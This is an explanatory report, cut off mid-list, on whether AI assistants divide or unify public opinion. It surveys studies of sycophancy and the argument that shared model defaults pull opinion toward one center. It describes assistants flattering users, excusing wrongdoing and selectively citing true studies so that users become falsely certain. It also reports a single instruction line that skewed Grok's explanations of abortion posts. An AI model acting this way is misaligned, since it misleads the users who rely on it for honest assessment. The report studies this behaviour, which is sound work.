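# Whether AI assistants divide public opinion or draw it toward one center

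## How an assistant's answers can change a whole public's views

AI assistants are chat products, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them political, moral and personal questions, as well as for help with homework and recipes. People disagree about how this affects public opinion. Some think assistants divide the public by confirming what each user already believes. Others think the public drifts toward one view because assistants give everyone much the same answer.

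Suppose Ruth thinks the law should let a doctor help a terminally ill adult to die, and Daniel thinks it should not. Both ask the same assistant whether the law should allow this, and both mention their own view.

Suppose the assistant agrees with each of them. It tells Ruth that a dying person's choice deserves respect and that her view is the humane one, and it tells Daniel that such laws put pressure on the frail and that his caution is wise. Both become a little surer of their views, and neither can see the other's reply.

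Now suppose Ruth and Daniel get the same reply, which surveys the arguments and ends by favoring a narrow law with strict safeguards. If each gives it some weight, their views move closer together. But if they use different products, one whose answers favor such a law and one whose answers oppose it, their views can move apart even if each product gives all its users the same answer.

Real replies are less clear-cut than this. An assistant can praise Daniel's caution and then list four considerations against his view, and it is unclear which part affects him more.

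Mirroring means giving back to a user the view that user already holds, and amplification means giving it back in a stronger or more confident form. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user beyond what the evidence or the merits support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that researchers have measured sycophancy in very different ways, from agreement with false claims to support for a user's politics. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. Assisted dying has no established right answer, but an assistant that endorses Ruth's and Daniel's conflicting verdicts on the same evening cannot be giving both of them its best assessment.

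### What an assistant is, and what can change its answers

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from statistical patterns in an enormous body of writing. The company that sells the assistant trains the model further to hold a helpful conversation, adds standing instructions, and offers it through a chat window.

The default is how an assistant answers when it has no information about the user and nobody has changed a setting. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews describes assistants as centralized systems that behave "basically the same way for everyone" until a user supplies some context. A default's center is the position it pulls users toward. The center need not be the political midpoint or the public's average view. In the example, it was a narrow law, but most of the public might want a broad law or none.

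Personalization is any adjustment of answers to one user. It can draw on memory of earlier chats, instructions the user has written, settings, or cues in the current conversation. If Ruth mentions that her father died in pain, that alone may change the reply.

A persona is a character or personality that the user selects or writes for the assistant. Daniel could ask for a blunt skeptic or a priest, and the same model may give different answers depending on which he chooses.

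Training on user approval adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly or choose over others. Unlike personalization, which changes the answers one user gets, it changes the model behind everyone's answers, including the default ones.

### How many people ask, and what they ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. This is the company's own worldwide count, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's reach within any one public. More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, which draws on OpenAI's consumer data.

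In a February 2026 survey, 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). The share was 61% among people aged 18 to 29 and 19% among those aged 65 and over.

The best evidence on what people ask comes from OpenAI Signals, a data release for which software sorts a million consumer messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from its files that practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages. This topic includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness. Writing came second at 21.4%. The work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2%, so the typical message may have become more personal.

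Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that 20.2% of consumer messages sought information in September, up from 16.7% in July 2024. Adding practical guidance brings the share to 48.3%, so nearly half of consumer messages ask for advice or information. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study that also found people were asking for something, rather than having a task done, about half the time.

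These shares are uncertain by several points. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers put information seeking at 24% of use by mid-2025. Signals gave the classifying software the same instructions but sampled differently, and its figure for June 2025 is 18.3%. The sample also leaves out business accounts, minors, and people who opted out of having their data used for training. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* reports a different breakdown from an outside panel of 12,321 Americans who shared their chat histories. Image and design requests were the largest category, at 17.6% of conversations, followed by information and entertainment at 14.4%.

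A bigger gap in the evidence for this report is that none of these published shares separates out political or moral questions. "Seeking information", for example, groups a question about abortion law with product questions and cooking help. Political and moral questions could be a tiny share of the total and still come from a great many people. If one weekly user in a hundred asked one such question, that would be 12 million people a week.

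It is easier to estimate how many people ask chatbots personal questions. According to figures cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

### Average, spread, group gap and variety

"Polarization" and "convergence" sound like opposites. Whether they are depends on what one measures, and the studies on this subject measure different things.

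The simplest measure is the average view. Spread is how far apart individuals' views lie, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's view and the average view. The group gap is the distance between the average views of two groups, such as two parties' supporters.

An example with six invented users shows how these can differ. Three belong to party A and three to party B, and each rates their support for the assisted-dying law from 0 to 10.

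| | Party A | Party B | Average | Spread | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3, 8 | 2, 7, 9 | 5 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 8, 10 | 6 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Each party gathers around its own line | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 4 |

In the second row, an assistant has moved all six users one point in the same direction. The spread and the gap are unchanged, so a study that measured only polarization would miss the shift in public opinion.

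In the third row, a hypothetical assistant infers each user's party and argues for that party's usual position. The member of party A who stood at 8 moves to 4, and the member of party B who stood at 2 moves to 6, so neither party has a dissenter any more. Spread falls by almost a third, but the gap between the parties doubles.

With two parties of equal size, the square of the total spread is the average squared spread inside the parties plus the square of half the gap between their averages. This sum fell from 8.67 + 1 = 9.67 to 0.67 + 4 = 4.67 because, although the parties moved apart, the disagreement inside each one shrank by much more.

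Measured polarization also depends on how a study groups people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices in economic and social tasks, some after chatting with an AI model and some without. They define polarization as the difference in average choices between people who initially leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Applying this definition to the six users means splitting them at the midpoint of the scale, regardless of party. Those who began below 5 averaged 2, and those who began above it averaged 8, a gap of 6. In the third row, these groups average 3.7 and 6.3, a gap of 2.7. The same movements that double the gap between parties therefore cut the gap between initial leanings by more than half.

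Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice drew choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together on their measure. This result concerns individuals and their first inclinations, and it does not directly show whether the distance between Republicans and Democrats changed.

Ratings on a scale also miss differences in people's reasons and wording. Two people can both be at 7, one because she watched a parent die and the other because he distrusts state control over the body. If both consult an assistant and then repeat the same paragraph on autonomy and safeguards, their ratings stay the same, but the public has fewer distinct arguments. Variety of expression is how many distinct arguments people offer and how much their wording differs. Researchers can measure it by counting the arguments in a set of essays or computing how similar the texts are. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of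 views, arguments or expression across a population, and it can happen with no change in the average, the spread or the gap.

### From one user to a public

Even if an experiment shows that one conversation moves people half a point toward the law, that is no reason to expect public opinion to move half a point.

An assistant's effect on average opinion depends partly on how many people use it. If the 44% of American adults who use ChatGPT all moved by half a point and nobody else did, the national average would move by 0.22 points. Even that is probably too high, since it assumes that every user asks about assisted dying. Use also varies by age. At Pew's rates of use, the average would rise by about 0.3 points among people under 30 and by about 0.1 among those 65 and over. If younger people already favored the law more, the gap between young and old would widen, even though every user had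 received the same answer.

Matthews recounts that in the mid-1960s, audience research found that 90% of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts. Those newscasts showed everybody the same stories on the same evening. An assistant, by contrast, mostly answers what each person thinks to ask, so even an identical default reaches people on different subjects and at different times. But an assistant's answers can also reach people who don't use it, as when Ruth repeats hers at dinner.

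Users send about 50% more messages a day after six months than when they started, according to OpenAI data reported by Search Engine Journal. The influence of these repeated conversations is harder to predict, because the effects could build on each other, level off after the first conversation, or fade between sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that bear on this, a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day or had no assistant. Users of the sycophantic version came to feel more understood by it, but their certainty in their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly. This is some evidence that the effects don't simply add up, though the study was short, the topics were personal rather than political, and the assistants kept no memory between chats.

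Users also have other sources. As Matthews observes, people who ask an assistant a question do not necessarily defer to its answer, and Daniel has a wife, a newspaper and perhaps a church. Friends and relatives can push back where an assistant did not, but assistants may also weaken this check. In the same three-week study, participants generally preferred to take personal problems to people close to them, although this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic assistant than among those with a neutral one. The difference is small, but if it lasted and grew, experiments that measure one conversation at a time would miss part of the effect.

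Finally, if people with different politics choose different assistants, which is called sorting, several defaults can divide a public that one default would have drawn together. The likely result is fragmentation, in which the public splits into groups that share fewer beliefs, facts and sources. The market looked concentrated in early 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined. If that is right, OpenAI's default has far more influence than any rival's, though other platforms also report hundreds of millions of users and these shares can change quickly.

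An assistant's effect on public opinion also depends on when people choose to consult it. It would divide a public more if people turned to it for the decisions where it pushed them further the way they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this by asking participants, before each choice, whether they wanted to talk to the chatbot about that task or save the conversation for a later one. They found no sign that people sought advice where it was more polarizing, and participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than the others did. However, participants could choose only whether to consult an AI model, not whose model to consult.

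## The case that flattering assistants harden beliefs and divide publics

The argument that assistants divide the public has four steps:

1. Assistants agree with users more often than they should.
2. Agreement makes users more certain of their views, or moves them to more extreme ones.
3. Users on opposite sides of a question each get this agreement.
4. Opposing groups therefore move further apart.

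Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. An assistant could flatter users without persuading them, or harden everyone's views without changing the distance between two parties. Researchers have studied the first two steps a good deal but have hardly studied the last.

### Facts, opinions, conduct and the person

"Agreeing with the user" can mean several things. Suppose Daniel wrongly tells an assistant that nearly all doctors oppose assisted dying. If the assistant goes along with this, it agrees with him on a factual claim, and anyone with a survey of doctors can catch the error. If he says the law should forbid the practice and the assistant replies that he is right, it agrees with him on an opinion, and no survey can settle whether it was right to agree. If he describes shouting at Ruth and the assistant replies that anyone would have done the same, it validates his conduct.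 If it calls him an unusually thoughtful man, it flatters him as a person, whether or not it agrees with him about the law.

An assistant can flatter a user while contradicting what the user wrote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They use the term social sycophancy for this broader affirmation of a user's actions, perspectives and self-image. Ibrahim and colleagues also list a less overt form, in which the assistant fails to challenge the way a user has framed a situation.

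The argument about division depends most on assistants agreeing with users' opinions, since this is what would push Ruth and Daniel in opposite directions. But much of what researchers have measured is agreement about facts and conduct. An assistant that excuses Daniel's shouting may make him a worse friend without changing his political views.

### How often assistants agree

Measured rates of sycophancy on factual questions are high but depend heavily on what a test counts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes two sets of results. Wang and colleagues found that a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries, but models switched from a correct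 answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. They used another language model to classify each reply by whether it affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do.

| Prompts | Number | Affirmed by humans | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
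| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 above the human rate |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | no human rate | 47% |

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. The paper's captions describe the results as differences from human rates of 39% and 0%, and no rate can be 49 percent more than zero. The differences of 48, 51 and 47 also average 48.7, which rounds to 49. On the advice questions, where the human rate was 39%, that puts the models' rate at about 87%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the figure to mean 49 percent more likely, which would put the models' rate at only about 58%, so the gap is larger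 than the press reported.

Other features of the measure make the findings less dramatic. The rate leaves out replies that neither affirmed nor disapproved of the user's action. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies took a side, so roughly a quarter of the 3,027 explicitly affirmed the user. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers picked posts that the community had already condemned, so any affirmation counts as excess.

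It also matters who the humans were. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues took the human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Ruth's friends would probably be gentler with her than either group. Cheng and colleagues did check the Reddit result against judgments from paid online workers, and it held.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran its own classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behavior in 9% of them, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%) (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was grading its own product, and its standard (whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept praise in proportion) differs from Cheng and colleagues' standard, so the 9% doesn't show that the problem shrank.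 The differences between topics do suggest that assistants agree most where answers are hardest to check. Conversation length may also matter. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which chatbots that store details about a user became more likely to agree during long conversations.

So assistants seem to affirm users too readily, at least about the users' own behavior. None of these figures measures how often an assistant endorses a political opinion merely because the user holds it.

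### What agreement does to one person

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their imagined behavior. The researchers adapted the quarrels from Reddit posts whose writers were condemned by the community but excused by GPT-4o. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot either to affirm users about as often as leading commercial products do or to disapprove.

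People who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Telling participants that a reply came from a human or from an AI made no significant difference to these results.

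The live chats are the better guide to ordinary life, and their effects were only about a third to two-thirds the size of those in the imagined quarrels. The study also compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one, with no neutral version and no group that went without AI, so part of the 1.04 points may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as implicit support. If so, an even-handed assistant might leave people feeling almost as justified as a flattering one.

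*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Conversations with disagreeable chatbots, which challenged people's beliefs, lowered both extremity and certainty. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

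This evidence comes much closer to supporting the argument, since the topics are political and the shift is away from the middle. However, the chatbots that produced these effects were set up either to agree with users or to challenge them. An ordinary assistant does some of each, so we can't infer its effect from the two extremes.

Rathje and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a sycophantic reply cause its effects. The one-sided presentation of facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation made the replies more enjoyable. So Daniel mostly enjoys being told that his caution is wise, but his view changes because he hears four considerations in favor of caution and none against it.

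*AI-Supported Information Seeking* found something similar for attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both, which suggests that effects would be weaker on attitudes to assisted dying or abortion, because most people have already heard the arguments.

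Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly report that participants described a chatbot that echoed them as "fair" or "honest". People discount advice from a source they think is slanted, but these participants had little reason to do so because the chatbot's slant matched their own.

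Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is self-reported. For *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people around the world about AI, drew on a semi-representative sample of just over 2,000 people. In that sample, 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain about their important beliefs, and 38.5% said the same of social media. The gap was proportionally larger for doubt, with 4.8% saying AI made them doubt their beliefs and 13.9% saying social media did.

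CIP attributes this to sycophancy, but the numbers don't establish that. Someone can reasonably become more certain of a belief after an assistant gives them good evidence for it. People may also bring different beliefs to an assistant than the ones they see strangers attack online. People are also not very good at reporting what changed their minds.

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, users of the sycophantic assistant did not grow more certain of their own perspective. Sinan Aral's research group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete, and is running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of it. The evidence that agreement hardens views is strongest for short conversations in which the chatbot supplies one-sided material, and weaker for general warmth over several weeks.

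### Why even a careful reasoner can end up overconfident

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that flattering assistants can mislead careful reasoners as well as vain or lazy people. They simulate a user who revises every belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and who still ends up badly wrong.

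To see how, take a factual question inside the dispute over assisted dying, namely whether such laws lead frail patients to feel pressured. Suppose Daniel thinks this is as likely as not. Studies of the question are noisy. If the laws do cause pressure, each study has a 3/5 chance of finding it. If they don't, each study still has a 2/5 chance of finding it by mistake. (The fractions are the ones Chandra and colleagues use.)

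By Bayes' rule, a study that finds pressure multiplies Daniel's odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. This raises his odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or from 50% to 60%. A study that finds no pressure divides his odds by 1.5, which lowers his probability from 50% to 40%.

Suppose the assistant knows of two studies that point in opposite directions. Someone who started at 50% and heard about both would multiply the odds by 1.5, then divide them by 1.5, and stay at 50%. Daniel has mentioned that he is worried about pressure, so the assistant tells him only about the study that found it, and he moves from 50% to 60%. Ruth also started at 50%, but she voiced doubts about the pressure, so she hears only about the other study and moves to 40%. They are now 20 points apart, although neither heard anything false and both updated correctly on the assumption that the assistant had picked a study at random. Twelve such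 replies in a row would take Daniel above 99%.

Daniel is mistaken about how the assistant chose the study. If the laws in fact cause no pressure, only 40% of studies find it, and an assistant that picked studies at random would gradually lead him to the truth. An assistant that picks the more agreeable of two studies can supply a worrying one unless both found nothing, which means 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time, so most of what Daniel hears supports the false view. If he knew about the selection, he would multiply his odds by only 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3, for each worrying study. He would also treat each failure to produce one as strong evidence against his fear.

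In each round of the full simulation, the user states one of the two views, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. This creates a feedback loop, since a user who leans toward a view voices it more often and hears more in its favor. With the numbers above and an assistant that always selects, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false view. Above that, more than half of the studies the user hears about will support it.

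Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that pleased the user in every reply and could make things up, it happened in half of the conversations. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

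They then tried restricting the chatbot to true statements, which lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly. Warned users were most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because they could recognize a chatbot that agreed with everything as sycophantic. Selected truths harmed them more than invented claims did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

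All of the simulated users began at 50%, and with a highly sycophantic chatbot some became sure of the truth while others became sure of the falsehood. This resembles a public splitting in two, except that the simulated users learn about the question only through one chatbot, with no newspapers, friends or second assistant. Chandra and colleagues also describe their settings as arbitrary, though plausible. Their simulation shows that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons well, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

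Batista and Griffiths reach a related result by proof. In their version, the assistant doesn't choose among real studies. It produces examples of the kind one would expect if the user's stated hypothesis were true. Write h for a hypothesis, d₀ for what the user knew at the start and d₁ for the assistant's example. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might get back, the user's belief after the exchange equals the belief before it:

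E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

This holds because the examples match exactly the proportions the user already expected, so on average they provide no new information. But each user treats them as new evidence and grows steadily more certain of some belief.

Both can be true, as an example with a hundred people shows. They all start at 50% on the question about pressure, and fifty voice each view. Of the fifty who voice the worry, about 30 get an example that supports the worry and 20 get one that doesn't. The numbers are reversed for the other fifty. In all, fifty people move up to 60% and fifty move down to 40%. The average is still 50%, but the spread grows from zero to ten points. If this continues, about half end up nearly certain that the laws cause pressure and half nearly certain that they don't.

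Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people's first guess in such puzzles is too narrow, such as "goes up by two". Participants then saw further sequences from GPT-5.1 and revised their guesses. When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the researchers told the model to pick sequences that fitted each person's guess, 8.4% did. Participants did no better when the model had no instruction about which sequences to pick, with 5.9% finding the rule.

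Confidence followed the same pattern, rising by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the uninstructed model, and falling by 56.8 with the random sequences. The 5.4-point rise is modest, and the larger harm is that about 94% of people using the uninstructed model were wrong and hardly any had reason to notice, whereas random sequences quickly disproved most wrong guesses. However, the task concerned a rule about even numbers, which is not tied to anyone's identity, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in politics.

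### From private certainty to a divided public

The proof by Batista and Griffiths implies that people can become more certain without the parties moving further apart, which is a problem for the last step of the argument. Suppose everyone in party A thinks it 60% likely that assisted-dying laws cause pressure, and everyone in party B thinks it 40% likely. The proof applies to each party separately. If people voice each view as often as they believe it, party A's average stays at about 60% and party B's at about 40%, however long they chat. Within each party, though, people become sure of one view or the other. In the end, six in ten people in party A are sure the laws cause pressure and four in ten are sure they don't. The spread of opinion has grown from 10 points to about 50, but the gap between the parties is still 20.

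So sycophancy can split a public into confident camps that cut across party lines. It drives the parties themselves apart only if people voice the view they favor at a rate higher than their confidence in it. Suppose members of party A always bring up the worry and members of party B always bring up the doubt. After one reply each, the averages are 61.5% and 38.5%, and the gap has grown from 20 points to 23. This pattern seems more realistic, since Daniel is unlikely to open four conversations in ten by arguing Ruth's side. But plenty of people ask political questions without giving any view, which leaves an assistant less to agree with. The effect on the parties therefore depends heavily on how people phrase political questions to assistants, which none of these experiments measured.

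The argument also needs assistants to agree with both sides about equally. If an assistant endorsed Ruth's view and gently corrected Daniel's, Daniel might become less certain and less extreme, judging by Rathje and colleagues' results with disagreeable chatbots. Experiments that randomly assign some people to an agreeable chatbot can't show whether products on the market treat both sides alike, because everyone in that group gets agreement regardless of their view.

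A direct test would follow supporters of both parties and compare how far apart their views are with and without the assistant. The closest test so far, by Conlon and Schwardmann, grouped people by first inclination instead of party. They found that a more sycophantic chatbot did not produce detectably more polarization than their ordinary one.

Greater certainty might still divide people whose positions don't change. If Ruth stays at 8 out of 10 on the law and Daniel at 2, but both become surer, they are no further apart, but each will be harder to persuade next time. The results on conduct suggest another way flattery could divide them. If an assistant tells each of them that they behaved well in their quarrel, each is less likely to call the other, and they lose a conversation that might have changed both their minds. Cheng and colleagues' live chats make this believable, but they measured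 people's willingness to repair personal conflicts just after the chat and did not track whether anyone later made contact.

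## The case that shared defaults draw users toward one center

In January 2026 a US immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and people on the social network X argued over whether she had been trying to run him over. Some of them asked Grok, X's built-in assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post by the investor Paul Graham. According to Matthews, Grok answered that she had not, and that the officer had no justification for using lethal force. Many of the conservatives in the thread disliked the answer. Matthews reports that the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar answers, with maybe a few more caveats.

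Products from competing companies gave roughly the same answer, and Grok gave it to people who didn't want it. If assistants mainly flattered their users, each side should have heard that it was right. This is a single incident, and Grok was replying in public, where everyone would have noticed if it had told the two sides different things. Matthews nevertheless thinks the incident is typical. In his view, the models converge on one picture of reality and often stick to it with hostile audiences.

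### Television, the printing press and the assistant

Matthews classifies communication technologies by how they affect a population's sense of reality. A diverging technology exposes people to more varied perspectives and factual claims than before, so their views of the world become less alike. A converging technology narrows what people encounter, so their views become more alike.

His classic example of a diverging technology is the printing press. It let Lutherans spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could. It also let scholars compare texts that no medieval monk could have seen side by side, and the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that this made contradictions between traditions more visible and harder to reconcile. His modern example is social media, because its algorithms show each person different content.

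Matthews's example of a technology that draws opinion together is American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. A channel competing with dozens of others gains viewers by being different, but the three networks had little to gain that way, and their newscasts came to resemble each other. They also relied on the same official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen, so they covered a narrow range of opinions. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), which makes much the same case as Matthews, adds that each network avoided unusual views because it wanted the broadest possible audience.

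Neither article idealizes this. Vox notes that the same media environment helped the US government wage a war on the basis of lies. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting segregation in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things on television without trouble, because attitudes in the country and its newsrooms had changed. So television pulled people toward a center that was narrow and sometimes wrong, but that could also move.

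Matthews expects assistants to work more like television than like social media. He accepts that elaborate instructions can make a model behave very differently from its default, but he thinks few people write them and that the case that matters for society is the ordinary question asked with little context.

Sycophancy is his main reason for doubt. He guesses, though he says he doesn't know, that assistants support outright delusions only for a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed this way is pushing companies to train the behavior out. His guess covers only the extreme cases. Less extreme sycophancy could also matter, since occasional sycophantic replies misled some of the simulated users in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

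### From a shared answer to an expert answer

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, builds on Matthews in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to March 3, 2026. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams as calling social media a democratizing technology that moved power from experts and established gatekeepers to the beliefs and tastes of the masses. Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back toward expert opinion.

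Social media, on his account, did not brainwash people with fake news. It showed voters opinions that were already widespread but that elites had kept out of print and off the air, and it made organizing around those opinions easier. It also rewarded performance, because a commentator who gets instant feedback in likes and reposts soon learns to say what the audience wants. An assistant has no crowd to play to when it answers one person in private. (It does have that one person, which is where the argument about flattery comes in.)

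Williams also thinks assistants may be better than human experts at changing minds. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarizes the essay, he points out that they are polite and that they can take a person through complicated evidence and address their particular doubts, which no mass medium could do. If Daniel worries that assisted-dying laws put pressure on frail patients, an assistant can ask what kind of pressure he means and go through the studies with him. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams compares assistants to the official bureaus of experts that the journalist Walter Lippmann wanted a century ago, which would gather the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Williams thinks commercial chatbots now do this job, in a form Lippmann could not have imagined.

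Matthews says that users will move toward one another, which could happen around any center. Williams goes further and says where the center is. His claim is easiest to defend on questions of fact, since researchers can study whether patients feel pressured and an assistant can report what they found. But there are no experts on how much weight a dying person's choice should have against that pressure, in the sense that there are experts on vaccines. When an assistant ends its survey of the arguments by favoring a narrow law with strict safeguards, it may sound as authoritative as when it reports a medical finding, and Daniel could easily mistake that judgment for a finding.

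Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says that his own heavy use of these models has influenced his view most. He also warns that experts are sometimes wrong, and that a public with less varied opinions would then be in danger. In a later interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he says there is enormous uncertainty about almost every aspect of AI's effects.

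Page (2026), by contrast, predicts in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power". The paper opens with a French scientist who defended a COVID-19 treatment by telling critics that he was a doctor and they were not. Both predictions could hold if expert opinion gains influence while individual experts lose it. For example, a patient who checks her doctor's advice with an assistant may trust the doctor less and the medical literature more.

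### Why competing assistants might answer alike

Matthews attributes the similar answers about Minneapolis to the companies doing the same kind of basic training on very similar, enormous collections of text. A model learns which words tend to follow which, so two models trained on nearly the same text will pick up nearly the same patterns, whoever owns them. This would explain why Grok doesn't simply reproduce Musk's politics. But it explains agreement on well-documented facts better than agreement on disputed values. The collections contain thousands of arguments on both sides of assisted dying, and nothing in them would lead a model to conclude in favor of a narrow law.

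The later stages of training may create a shared default. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that companies combine many raters' preferences into a single score and train the model to raise it, which suits an "average user" who may not exist. The datasets also come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, and Gârbacea cites research in which models described Western weddings when asked what a wedding looks like. What is common in one country can therefore become the default for users everywhere, and that default would pull Indian or Nigerian users toward the center more strongly than American users.

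The small number of companies also matters, as it did in television, because it limits the number of defaults. Those companies' products can still give many different answers, however. Convergence might end if the market for assistants came to look like cable, with many products competing for attention. It would then be profitable to build one assistant for conservatives and another for socialists.

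The commercial argument is that companies profit from accuracy. Roper quotes Williams as saying that companies hope for huge profits from putting expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands, and that this goal "cuts against" building products that give partisan or misleading answers. A company whose assistant says dangerous or plainly false things also risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. This argument seems right for a law firm or a hospital choosing an assistant, but accuracy only sells where customers can recognize it. Daniel will find out if his assistant gets a train time wrong, but he has no similar way to find out that it has been too favorable to his opinion of assisted dying. The commercial pressure for accuracy is therefore weakest on the political and moral questions that matter most here.

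Roper has a different objection, about ownership. He says that we have exchanged media owners for AI companies that have no interest in speaking truth to power, and that the models take in the prejudices of their training text along with the knowledge. Similar training data may give companies similar starting points, but a company can move its model's center without changing the data, by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes how researchers rebuilt the Grok feature that explains posts on X and tested it on posts about abortion. Its explanations were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream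 narratives if necessary".

### What the Financial Times measured

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the convergence argument is by John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, in a column of March 28, 2026. His analysis went roughly as follows, according to Hvylya and to UnHerd (2026), a British magazine that published a hostile critique a week later:

1. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views.
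2. He created simulated users, which were themselves language models. Half had no information about their politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.
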